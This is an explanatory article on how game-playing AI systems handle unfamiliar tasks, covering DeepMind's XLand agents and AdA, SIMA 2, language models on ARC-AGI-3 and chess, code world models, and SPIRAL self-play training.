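An XLand task consists of a world, a game and sometimes other players. A program generates the world by arranging floors and ramps at different heights and adding movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds.

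The game gives each player a goal, which the program assembles from about 200 simple conditions, such as holding the purple sphere or seeing an opponent. It joins these with "and" and "or". A goal might be:

(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow cube) OR (see the opponent)

The player earns one point for each step at which its goal is true. A task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no score can exceed 900. Hide and seek needs only one condition per player. The seeker earns points while it sees the hider, and the hider earns points while it is unseen. Stooke and colleagues calculate that goals with three alternatives, each made of three conditions, allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

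The agent receives the camera image, a signal showing whether it is holding something, and its own goal. It does not receive its points or the other players' goals. The goal is given as a code built from the fixed list of conditions, although DeepMind's announcement mentions a "text description", and the agent could not follow an instruction in ordinary English. In a comment on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, a reader warns that anyone who imagines the agents receiving goals in language will easily overestimate the result.

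### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated tasks are too hard or too easy for an agent to learn from, so the training program first lets the agent attempt each new task ten times and compares its scores with those of a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores high, the agent reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly. With the example thresholds given by Stooke and colleagues, the program rejects a task if the agent scores more than 450 in any attempt, if it doesn't beat the random player by at least 2 points in every attempt, or if the random player averages 5 or more.

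These thresholds change during training. DeepMind trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another on a separate set of validation tasks, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. DeepMind repeated the process for five generations, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. In a comparison run, agents trained without this selection of tasks scored about 65% lower on the tasks they found hard.

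### What the 2021 agents could do

Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. The 200 billion training steps equal roughly 850 years of play, which is more play than MuZero needed for all 57 Atari games combined.

For the main test, Stooke and colleagues held out 1,678 combinations of world and game and paired each with seven kinds of co-player, which made 11,746 tasks. The final agent scored at least one point in 95% of them. The rest, such as making an unwilling opponent pick up an object, were impossible even for a person. But one point out of 900 is an easy threshold to meet. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level set by a mixture of earlier agents, so the figure does not compare the agent with people.

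The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, some of which included situations that training could not produce. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor in a world without a ramp, which the generator never produces for training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was looking for a ramp hidden under the objects or just stirring things up because it did not know what to do. DeepMind says such behaviour often looks accidental but occurs consistently.

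The agent failed completely at other hand-made tasks. When an object lay across a chasm, the agent fell in and could not get out, since no training world had contained such a trap. It also failed when it needed several ramps. In another task, the co-player followed the agent everywhere, but the agent never discovered that it only had to lead the co-player to a certain floor.

Stooke and colleagues fine-tuned the agent separately on a number of hand-made tasks, for 100 million steps each, which took half an hour of computing but equals about five months of play. The agent's average score rose from 39% of the 900-point maximum to 77%. New agents trained for the same 100 million steps from random starting weights averaged about 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. This is much clearer evidence of positive transfer than ScaleZero's one-point lead, because both groups had equal training on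 the new tasks.

### How an agent can learn while its weights stay fixed

AdA's weights stay fixed during a test, as the KataGo bot's did against Kellin Pelrine, but AdA also has a memory that lasts from one attempt to the next. Its choice of action depends on both:

action = π(memory; θ)

AdA's weights stay the same while its memory fills with its observations, actions and rewards, so the same network can act differently on the second attempt. MuZero also receives some history when it plays Atari, but only about two seconds' worth.

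Suppose a player has to combine two of three objects, and only one of the three possible pairs is right. A player without memory has a 1/3 chance of choosing the right pair on every attempt. A player that remembers its mistakes has a 1/3 chance on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second and 1 on the third.

A memory is useful only if the network has learned what to store and how to use it. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained AdA on episodes of one to six attempts at the same task. The program reset the world after each attempt but erased AdA's memory only when the episode ended and a new task began. Over many episodes, training favoured weights that made AdA explore during early attempts and then exploit what it had found, because such weights earned more reward. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or learning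 to learn.

AdA's memory is a transformer with an effective reach of 1,800 steps, exactly enough for six attempts at the maximum length of 40 seconds. It directly stores only the most recent part of this span, and older steps affect it only through their traces in what it stores. A simpler recurrent network, which must compress the past into one running summary, did not adapt. Like MuZero, AdA learns a model that predicts rewards, values and policies, but AdA does not use tree search. Its model looks only a few steps ahead and serves mainly to train the network.

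For AdA, DeepMind added rules to XLand that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. XLand can hide a whole rule, or only one of the objects or the relation that triggers it, so the player has to experiment. The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Training prioritized the tasks in which AdA's last attempt seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible.

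### One task from the first attempt to the last

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to find out which objects to combine. If it combines the wrong ones, they vanish, and it reaches a dead end for the rest of that attempt.

During the first two attempts, AdA tries different combinations and finds either the solution or the dead end. If it hits the dead end, that attempt fails, but the objects are reset for the next one and AdA remembers the mistake. Once AdA has found the right pair, it stops exploring. In later attempts, it collects the correct objects more directly and brings them together faster. By the eighth attempt, it scores nearly as well as a version of AdA fine-tuned on the test tasks.

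AdA's weights don't change between the first attempt and the eighth. When the episode ends, the program erases AdA's memory, so if AdA met the task again, it would have to rediscover the right pair, which a person would probably remember.

### Comparison with human players

The two XLand studies differ in scale and in what they tested. The AdA figures are for the version that plays alone.

| | First XLand agents, 2021 | AdA, 2023 |
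|---|---|---|
| Steps of training | 200 billion | 100 billion |
| Length of one attempt | 2 minutes | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Receives its reward as input | no | yes |
| Held-out generated tasks | 11,746 | 1,000 |
| Held-out hand-made tasks | 42 | 30 |
| Attempts per task in the test | 1 | up to 13 |

AdA scored higher with more attempts in over 80% of the generated tasks. A second version of AdA, trained partly on tasks for two cooperating players, improved in almost 90% of its own test tasks. Pairs of these agents learned to divide the work during the test.

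Human players also attempted the 30 hand-made tasks. Their median score and AdA's both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA's improved at least as steeply, particularly over the first few. The human players reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also compared the two after scaling each by its own best result. This scaling allows a fair comparison of how quickly each improves, but it removes any difference in how well they play.

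The median also hides tasks that only people or only AdA could solve. People solved Spacer Tool, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA did not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved Small Workstation, which people couldn't, probably because it demands very precise control.

AdA can keep learning for only a limited time. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues trained agents with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, the agents kept adapting for more than half an hour. AdA's speed on a new task depends on about 420 years of earlier play.

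### What has changed since MuZero

MuZero has to be trained again for each new game. AdA learns a new task in minutes after its training has finished, so the trained agent itself can learn, at least for tasks of this kind.

AdA's range of tasks is much narrower than MuZero's, however. MuZero's method works for Go and for Breakout, which have almost nothing in common, and the agents it trains reach superhuman strength. AdA's tasks are short and share the same body, objects and physics, and people at DeepMind designed the system that generates them.

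One could therefore object that AdA only interpolates, since every test task lies somewhere between its training tasks and AdA blends solutions it already has. The design of XLand gives this objection some support. Stooke and colleagues deliberately made the task space smooth, so that a small change to a game changes its properties only slightly. This helps with training, but it also means that many held-out tasks closely resemble training tasks. For instance, the 2021 agents had never played hide and seek, but they had played games in which they had to see the other player while that player pursued some other goal.

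Bauer and colleagues put the number of possible tasks at more than 10⁴⁰, so the training pool contained fewer than one in 10²⁹ of them. This only weakly answers the objection, because a great many of those tasks differ only in details like the colour of a cube.

The hidden rules are better evidence that AdA does more than blend old solutions. Two tasks can look identical to AdA at the start and still require different pairs of objects. AdA cannot work out which pair is right from old solutions alone, so it must have learned a procedure in training for finding out during the test. It also made some use of a demonstration when another agent played the first attempt for it, which had never happened in training.

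One can still call this interpolation, but between ways of experimenting. The failures fit that description. AdA failed when the solution required a kind of tool use it had rarely met, and the 2021 agents walked into a chasm because training had never punished them for it. Scores on held-out tasks rose when the researchers enlarged the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion, which suggests that AdA's ability to adapt depends on how much variety it has seen. Human demonstrations helped with some tasks but could not make up for gaps in the training tasks. AdA therefore has task-agnostic competence within XLand, but nobody has shown that this competence carries over to Atari games or chess.

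### A learning rule discovered by machine

DeepMind has also extended the learning method. MuZero's designers wrote its loss formula by hand, but *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a program to find the rule by which an agent updates its policy and predictions. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), explored whether a program could find alternatives to concepts as basic as the value function.

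The search for a rule has two levels. Many agents learn to play many games under a candidate rule, and the program then adjusts the rule so that agents who learn under it do better. Once the rule is finished, it trains a new agent like this:

θ ← θ + U(play; η)

U is the update rule, with parameters η. In a new game, η stays fixed and the agent's weights θ change, whereas in AdA θ stays fixed and only the memory changes.

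According to a published summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, or 1,386% on the human-normalized scale, and outperformed earlier rules designed by people. An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so we can't compare this figure directly with MuZero's median of 2,041%. Disco57 also worked on three benchmarks that weren't used to discover it: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a dungeon game. Disco103, a rule discovered using a more varied set of games, did better still.

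This makes the learning method more general in the same sense as the steps from AlphaGo to MuZero, because people no longer have to write the update rule. It doesn't make the trained agents any broader. An agent that learns NetHack with Disco57 learns by a better method, but it gains no knowledge of Crafter and still needs its own training run.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar video games

XLand's agents learned everything from experience in XLand. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) instead describes an agent built on Gemini, Google DeepMind's large language model, which had already learned from text and images. The team trained a small version of Gemini to play 3D video games, first mainly on recordings of people playing and then with reinforcement learning. The agent receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language, and it controls the game through a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it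 can operate almost any computer game without new input or output layers.

DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on games left out of the agent's training. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, and in 50 kinds of Minecraft task, SIMA 2 did clearly better than its predecessor, SIMA 1, which was not based on Gemini. It completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 kinds. In The Gunk, an adventure game with an unfamiliar suction tool, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person told it what to do at each stage.

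Some of these games were newer to SIMA 2 than others. Gemini's training data contained a great deal about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. ASKA, which became available only in June 2024, is a better test of how SIMA 2 handles something new, though it still involves gathering, building and fighting, as the training games do.

For comparison, the team recruited people who had played video games but neither of these two. On a selection of the tasks, they succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time, but cautions that people and agents fail for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while SIMA 2 more often searched in the wrong places. The team counted only first attempts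 because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out the quick improvement that lets people pull ahead, which is the kind AdA's training was designed to produce.

Gemini's general knowledge was not enough by itself. Without the training on games, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. But the training also weakened other abilities. SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15% lower in mathematics and 20% lower in science. The SIMA Team calls this a minor loss, but it is another case of interference.

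SIMA 2 improved in ASKA through further training, which changed its weights. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored recordings of the attempts from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts. In a trial with a fixed list of tasks, its scores rose over successive rounds until every task passed 50, the threshold for success, and on some tasks it scored higher than the recordings of human players. No person had to demonstrate the game or write a reward for it, but the team had calibrated Gemini's scoring against a small set of human preferences.

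## General-purpose language models in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2's language model needed further training on video games before it could play them well, but other language models attempt new games without that training. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, much of it written by people, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. Its strengths are roughly the reverse of MuZero's. The same weights can attempt almost any game presented as text or images, but language models have played chess far worse than programs built for chess.

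### Small games without instructions

The main test of this breadth is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo an action or select a cell. The player is not told what the actions do or how to win. The game waits for each action, so reflexes don't help.

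The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if a program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

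One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, played it in a setup that let the model write and run code. Astra started with a program for navigating the maze. It then wrote one for combat and one for the patrols' movements, and used another to check its predictions against what the game showed. These programs predicted what each action leads to, as MuZero's dynamics function does, but Astra wrote them while playing instead of training new weights.

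Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the game. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation has published 25 games, which contain 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on a program-writing agent. It keeps another 110 games private, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a competition.

### How the score compares a player with people

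Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two fully solved it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they used and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline. People who gave up don't count, so on hard levels the baseline probably represents better players than average. The score for a level is:

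level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 100, it scores 1%. A model that finishes a level in fewer actions than the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on that level, but its total for the game cannot exceed 100%.

Later levels count for more. Take an invented game with five levels, in which a model finishes the first three in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then gets stuck. If the baselines are 10, 20 and 30, its level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%:

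game score = (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 15%

Matching the baseline on all three levels would have earned 6 ÷ 15 = 40%.

MuZero's way of learning does not suit this test. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. If the median is 50 actions, the model gets 250, whereas even Atari 100k allows 100,000 decisions per game. Rewards are also sparse, as in Montezuma's Revenge. The designers wanted random play to win a normal level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it wins the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355.

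StochasticGoose, a small convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It predicted which actions would change the screen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as an informed search that relied on chance to reach a solution.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50% in the revised version of the paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another.

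A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It sends the model each new screen, passes the model's chosen action back to the game, and determines what the model can still see from earlier turns. The model's weights do not change during play, so anything it learns about the game has to be kept in what the harness retains from those turns, much as AdA kept its discoveries in its memory.

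ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. If a model works out that touching a blue block opens a gate but leaves this out of its notes, it may have to discover the rule again later. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning, the hidden working it produces before answering. When the record gets long, this harness uses compaction, which condenses earlier material so the model can keep using it.

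OpenAI had shown the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first level of the game cd82, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning and compaction. The Decoder reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with these settings.

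Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many reports overstated the difference between the models by comparing this with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the Provider Adapter. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with its other score, 38.3%, is also doubtful. OpenAI says Sol's score tripled, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures probably differ in more than the two settings.

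For Astra, ARC Prize published a full comparison. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much working the model does before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are 37 percentage points apart, but they come from different effort settings. At high effort, the gap is 45 points. Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that does no hidden reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

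### Which score to believe

The foundation had reasons to be suspicious of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games. It also reports that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another game. Part of the intelligence behind the higher score came from the harness's designers.

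The Provider Adapter is less of a problem because it is not a strategy for these games. The Decoder reports that Chollet told critics of OpenAI's July result that general settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter and that the record relied on heavy prompt optimization. Rivals' lack of access matters for ranking companies. On prompt optimization, ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions memory and compaction, but no instructions about the games.

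The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can learn in a new game, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $12.78 per attempted game, plus a bonus of $5 for each one they solved.

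### How unfamiliar are these games?

A model could also do well because its developer trained it on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not companies intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used those tests' standard code for colours, which the prompt did not mention.

The foundation tried to make such preparation less useful. Its private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. It also wants to limit the official leaderboard to models that have not been specially prepared. But outsiders can't inspect everything that went into a commercial model's training, so they can't rule out practice on similar games. If Astra did have such practice, its breadth would be closer to AdA's, which extends to new tasks from a family it was trained on.

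The low scores in March may also have understated what language models could do. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the ideas behind five public ARC-AGI-3 games as games played with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29 steps per level in these versions, compared with 47 for people. The model had scored only 0.40% on the private games. The text versions do not match the originals exactly and the private games are harder, but the result suggests that reading a large grid was part of the difficulty.

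*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format cannot be the obstacle, because models solved games in the same format with the right harness. But the Duke harness let the model use Python code to extract information from past screens, so it had less to take in directly. The model could therefore have succeeded even if it had trouble reading grids.

Astra scored 99.9%, but ARC Prize does not claim that it has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. They are also short, with successful human attempts taking a median of 8.1 minutes. Near-perfect scores show that Astra learns such games as efficiently as people do when they first play them, but not that it could reach expert strength in a game that people study for years.

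### Chess without an engine

Chess is a better test of that kind of depth. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, launched Game Arena in 2025 with matches between language models. According to a post quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, they played "not very well atm". Chessdom reported that the models received positions only as text and could not use other software, and that nothing prevented them from attempting illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, which had eight participants.

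The lasting ranking comes from a much larger set of games in which every model plays every other one. Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, while Chessdom quotes the organizers as using more than 40. Google later added poker and the social deduction game Werewolf. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking at the time of that update, which HKU SPACE AI Hub (2026) reposted on 3 February.

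Leading this ranking only means beating other language models. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays at the level of a human amateur. Some even lost to a program that moved at random.

Specialist engines are in a different class. The engine Stockfish has passed 3,700 on the Elo scale, Chessdom reports. Elo ratings predict the weaker player's average result from the difference in ratings, d, counting a draw as half a point:

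expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400))

If the 1100 in Maia's name were on the same scale as Stockfish's rating, Stockfish would be rated 2,600 points higher, and Maia could expect to score about one point in three million games. This is only a rough illustration, because engine and human ratings come from different groups of players. The gap is still very large, and MuZero already played chess at a superhuman level in 2019.

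These results cover the language models available at the time, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. Astra improved so much on ARC-AGI-3 that it might also play much better chess, although the two tests require different abilities. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover simple rules quickly, while a chess player already knows the rules and has to calculate further than a strong opponent. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* draws a similar distinction between language models and Stockfish, which evaluates millions of positions per second.

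### What familiarity with chess explains

Chess is also a poor test of how a model handles something new. Books and websites contain huge numbers of chess games, openings and explanations, so a language model has probably read far more about chess than any person has. When it plays a sensible opening, it may be recalling one. ChessArena therefore examines whether language models reason strategically or mainly recognize patterns.

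This doubt makes good chess less impressive, but unfamiliarity can't explain why a model trained on thousands of explanations of forks and pins still loses to an amateur-level program. Knowing about a game is evidently different from being able to calculate in it. Practice can help, as when the ChessArena team trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, further on chess and its play came close to that of much larger reasoning models. Such training develops depth in one game by the same means as MuZero, although it starts from a network that already has a great deal of knowledge.

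A fairer test of the effect of familiarity would compare well-known and invented games under the same conditions. A study of programs that language models write for themselves does at least part of this.

### A language model that writes the simulator

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, combined a language model with the tree search that AlphaZero and MuZero use. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in English and recordings of five plays of the game. Gemini then wrote a Python simulator, which they call a code world model. Its functions list the legal moves, update the position, detect the end of the game and return the result.

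First drafts often contain errors, so the system turns every step of the recorded games into a test. If the simulator predicts a different position or result, or allows the wrong moves, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code. This repeats until all tests pass or Gemini has made 500 attempts. Connect Four took two calls to Gemini on average, and backgammon took about 17. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished simulator to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each one.

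The study used ten games. Six were already well known: backgammon, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Leduc poker (a simplified form of poker), gin rummy and a bargaining game. The researchers invented the other four so that they could not have appeared in Gemini's training data: generalized tic-tac-toe, generalized chess, Quadranto and Hand of War. In five of the ten games, including Quadranto and Hand of War, some information is hidden from players. For these games, Gemini also writes a function that estimates what is hidden, such as an opponent's cards.

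The combined system played 100 matches in each seat against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. The players did not receive a list of legal moves, and a player that attempted an illegal move forfeited the match. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw.

| Game | Invented for the study | Wins going first | Wins going second | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
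| Backgammon | no | 100 | 100 | 200 of 200 |
| Connect Four | no | 100 | 100 | 3 of 200 |
| Tic-tac-toe | no | 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | yes | 89 | 93 | 0 of 182 |
| Generalized chess | yes | 100 | 100 | 189 of 200 |
| Quadranto | yes | 91 | 75 | 16 of 166 |
| Hand of War | yes | 35 | 33 | 16 of 68 |

Lehrach and colleagues report that the system beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of War. Nearly all its wins in backgammon and generalized chess were forfeits, which show that Gemini could not reliably produce legal moves in the required format but provide little evidence about its strategy. The results in Connect Four, generalized tic-tac-toe and Quadranto are better evidence that search found stronger moves. The system also earned clearly more than Gemini in the bargaining game.

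Gemini did not consistently do better at familiar games. It forfeited every match of backgammon, which its training data must have covered, but none of generalized tic-tac-toe, which was new to it. It drew almost every game of ordinary tic-tac-toe but lost most games of the generalized version. That difference is consistent with Gemini relying on its training data, but the generalized version may also be harder, since it has 36 possible moves instead of nine.

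### Where the simulators fail

The method failed at gin rummy. Even after 500 attempts, the simulator got only about three-quarters of the test steps right, which Lehrach and colleagues attribute to the game's complicated scoring. The system still won against Gemini, but only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the matches. Against a search that used the true rules, the system forfeited 94% of its matches.

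Mistakes can also remain in a simulator that passes its tests. The five recorded games come from random play, which may never reach a position where a rare rule applies. Backgammon simulators passed every test but still got about seven in 10,000 new steps wrong. The researchers say the system plays games without hidden information about as well as a search that uses the true rules. In their detailed results, however, the true-rules search beat the system in 92 of 100 backgammon matches in one seat and 93 of 100 in the other. In Connect Four, whichever moved first usually won.

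*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper on getting smaller models to write such simulators, states that search can begin immediately and play well, assuming the program is correct.

### What replaces MuZero's training

The method does away with most of what MuZero has to learn for each game.

| Task | MuZero | Code world model |
|---|---|---|
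| Represent the position | trained function h | the simulator's record of the position |
| Predict the result of a move | trained function g | the simulator's rules |
| Suggest promising moves | trained function f | nothing; search begins without a preference |
| Estimate who is winning | trained function f | ten random continuations, or a formula written by Gemini |
| Use recorded play | adjust weights over a million batches | check the code against five games |

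In one respect, this approach is a step back from MuZero to AlphaZero, because the system again needs the rules, although a language model programs them instead of an engineer. The search resembles that of the older general game players, but the language model lets it start from rules in ordinary English instead of a logical notation.

Each new game still requires a written description of its rules and five recorded games, so a working version of the game must already exist. Someone also has to express its moves and observations in a standard software format. For games with hidden information, the main experiments used recordings that revealed the hidden cards. When the recordings did not reveal them, the simulators were less accurate, but the system still generally matched or beat Gemini.

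The system also doesn't get better with practice, because Gemini finishes the simulator before play begins. Since searching before every move can be slow, Lehrach and colleagues also trained networks that choose moves directly. As with MuZero, each game required separate training. They did this for every game except gin rummy, using ten million steps of play inside the simulator. In the games without hidden information, these networks usually lost to tree search.

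The method as published would not be able to play ARC-AGI-3's games, because they have no written rules and are presented visually. Other systems have started to handle such games. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a prize to The Duck, in which a small open-source language model treats each game as a programming problem and repeatedly writes code, acts and looks at the results. Astra wrote its programs for tu93 in a similar way, inferring the rules during play.

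### Trading depth for breadth

Each MuZero player is strong because it practised a single game. A language model has to use the same weights for chess, law and cooking, and most of its training is not about choosing good moves. It therefore starts a new game with useful general knowledge but without the precise judgement that millions of games of self-play produce. Further training can add some of this judgement but may weaken other abilities, as happened with SIMA 2 in mathematics and science.

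A language model can avoid the trade-off by using tools. With access to a computer, it could run Stockfish and play superhuman chess, but the chess skill would be Stockfish's. The skill is harder to attribute when the model writes the program itself. In the code world model, Gemini contributes an understanding of the rules, while people supplied the search that uses it to find good moves. When Astra wrote its own search programs and planners, more of the skill was its own. ARC Prize still treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers did not even have a scratch pad.

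No one has shown that the combination matches MuZero's playing strength either. The code world models played against Gemini, random players and a search with 1,000 simulations, not against champions or specialist engines. Their search has no trained policy or value function, so it relies on random continuations or a simple formula. These work in small games but guide the search poorly in a game as deep as Go.

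ARC-AGI-3 counts Astra's actions in the new game but not the text and practice in its earlier training. MuZero starts a new game with no such training, so a comparison of their breadth reflects differences in what the two systems already know as well as in how they learn.

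## Self-play as training for language models

MuZero's chess network was trained only on games of chess it played against itself. A language model can play a game and answer mathematics problems with the same weights, so researchers can test whether training on the game improves its mathematics. Since 2025, several teams have reported that it does. They disagree about whether self-play creates this mathematical ability or brings out what the model had already learned from human text.

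### Three simple games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck), and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about 4 billion weights. It is a "base" model, meaning it has been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions.

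One language model plays both sides. On each turn it receives a written description of the game and the role it is playing, writes out some reasoning and ends with a move. When the game is over, each side gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training then makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely, and the next games use the updated weights. The main runs took 400 training steps, which lasted about 25 hours on eight graphics processors.

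SPIRAL does not use tree search. MuZero's search produces an improved policy for every position, whereas SPIRAL judges everything the model wrote during a game by the final result alone. In *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the difficulty of using simple reinforcement learning to determine which of 100,000 or more tokens, or pieces of text, led to the right answer.

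### One round of Kuhn poker

The three cards are a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. If one player bets a second chip, the other can match it (call) or give up the first chip (fold). After a call, the higher card wins.

Suppose the model holds the jack and the opponent bets. The jack can't win, so the expected results in chips are:

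call: 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2

fold: −1

Liu and colleagues print a sample of the model's reasoning that makes this calculation. The queen is harder to play because the opponent may hold the jack or the king. Suppose the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three. A quarter of its bets are then bluffs:

call: ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1

Calling is now exactly as good as folding, but it is better against an opponent who bluffs more often. In self-play, the opponent's strategy changes as the model learns, so the best play with a queen changes too.

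### An average for each role

Some roles are easier to win from than others. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage, so a win for the second player is stronger evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results R for each role in each game:

b ← 0.95 × b + 0.05 × R

advantage = R − b

In an invented example, the first player's average is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. If the first player wins, its average rises to 0.43 and its advantage is 0.57. If the second player wins, its average rises to −0.33 and its advantage is 1.33. Training changes the weights in proportion to the advantage, so the second player's less expected win changes them more than twice as much.

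Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. Its mathematics score then fell from 35% to 12%.

### Results on mathematics and reasoning tests

Liu and colleagues tested the model on eight sets of problems that they did not use in training. The first six are mathematical, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B-Base.

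| Test | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 78.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.6 | 13.7 | 19.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 37.6 | 41.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| Minerva Math | 29.4 | 40.1 | 42.6 |
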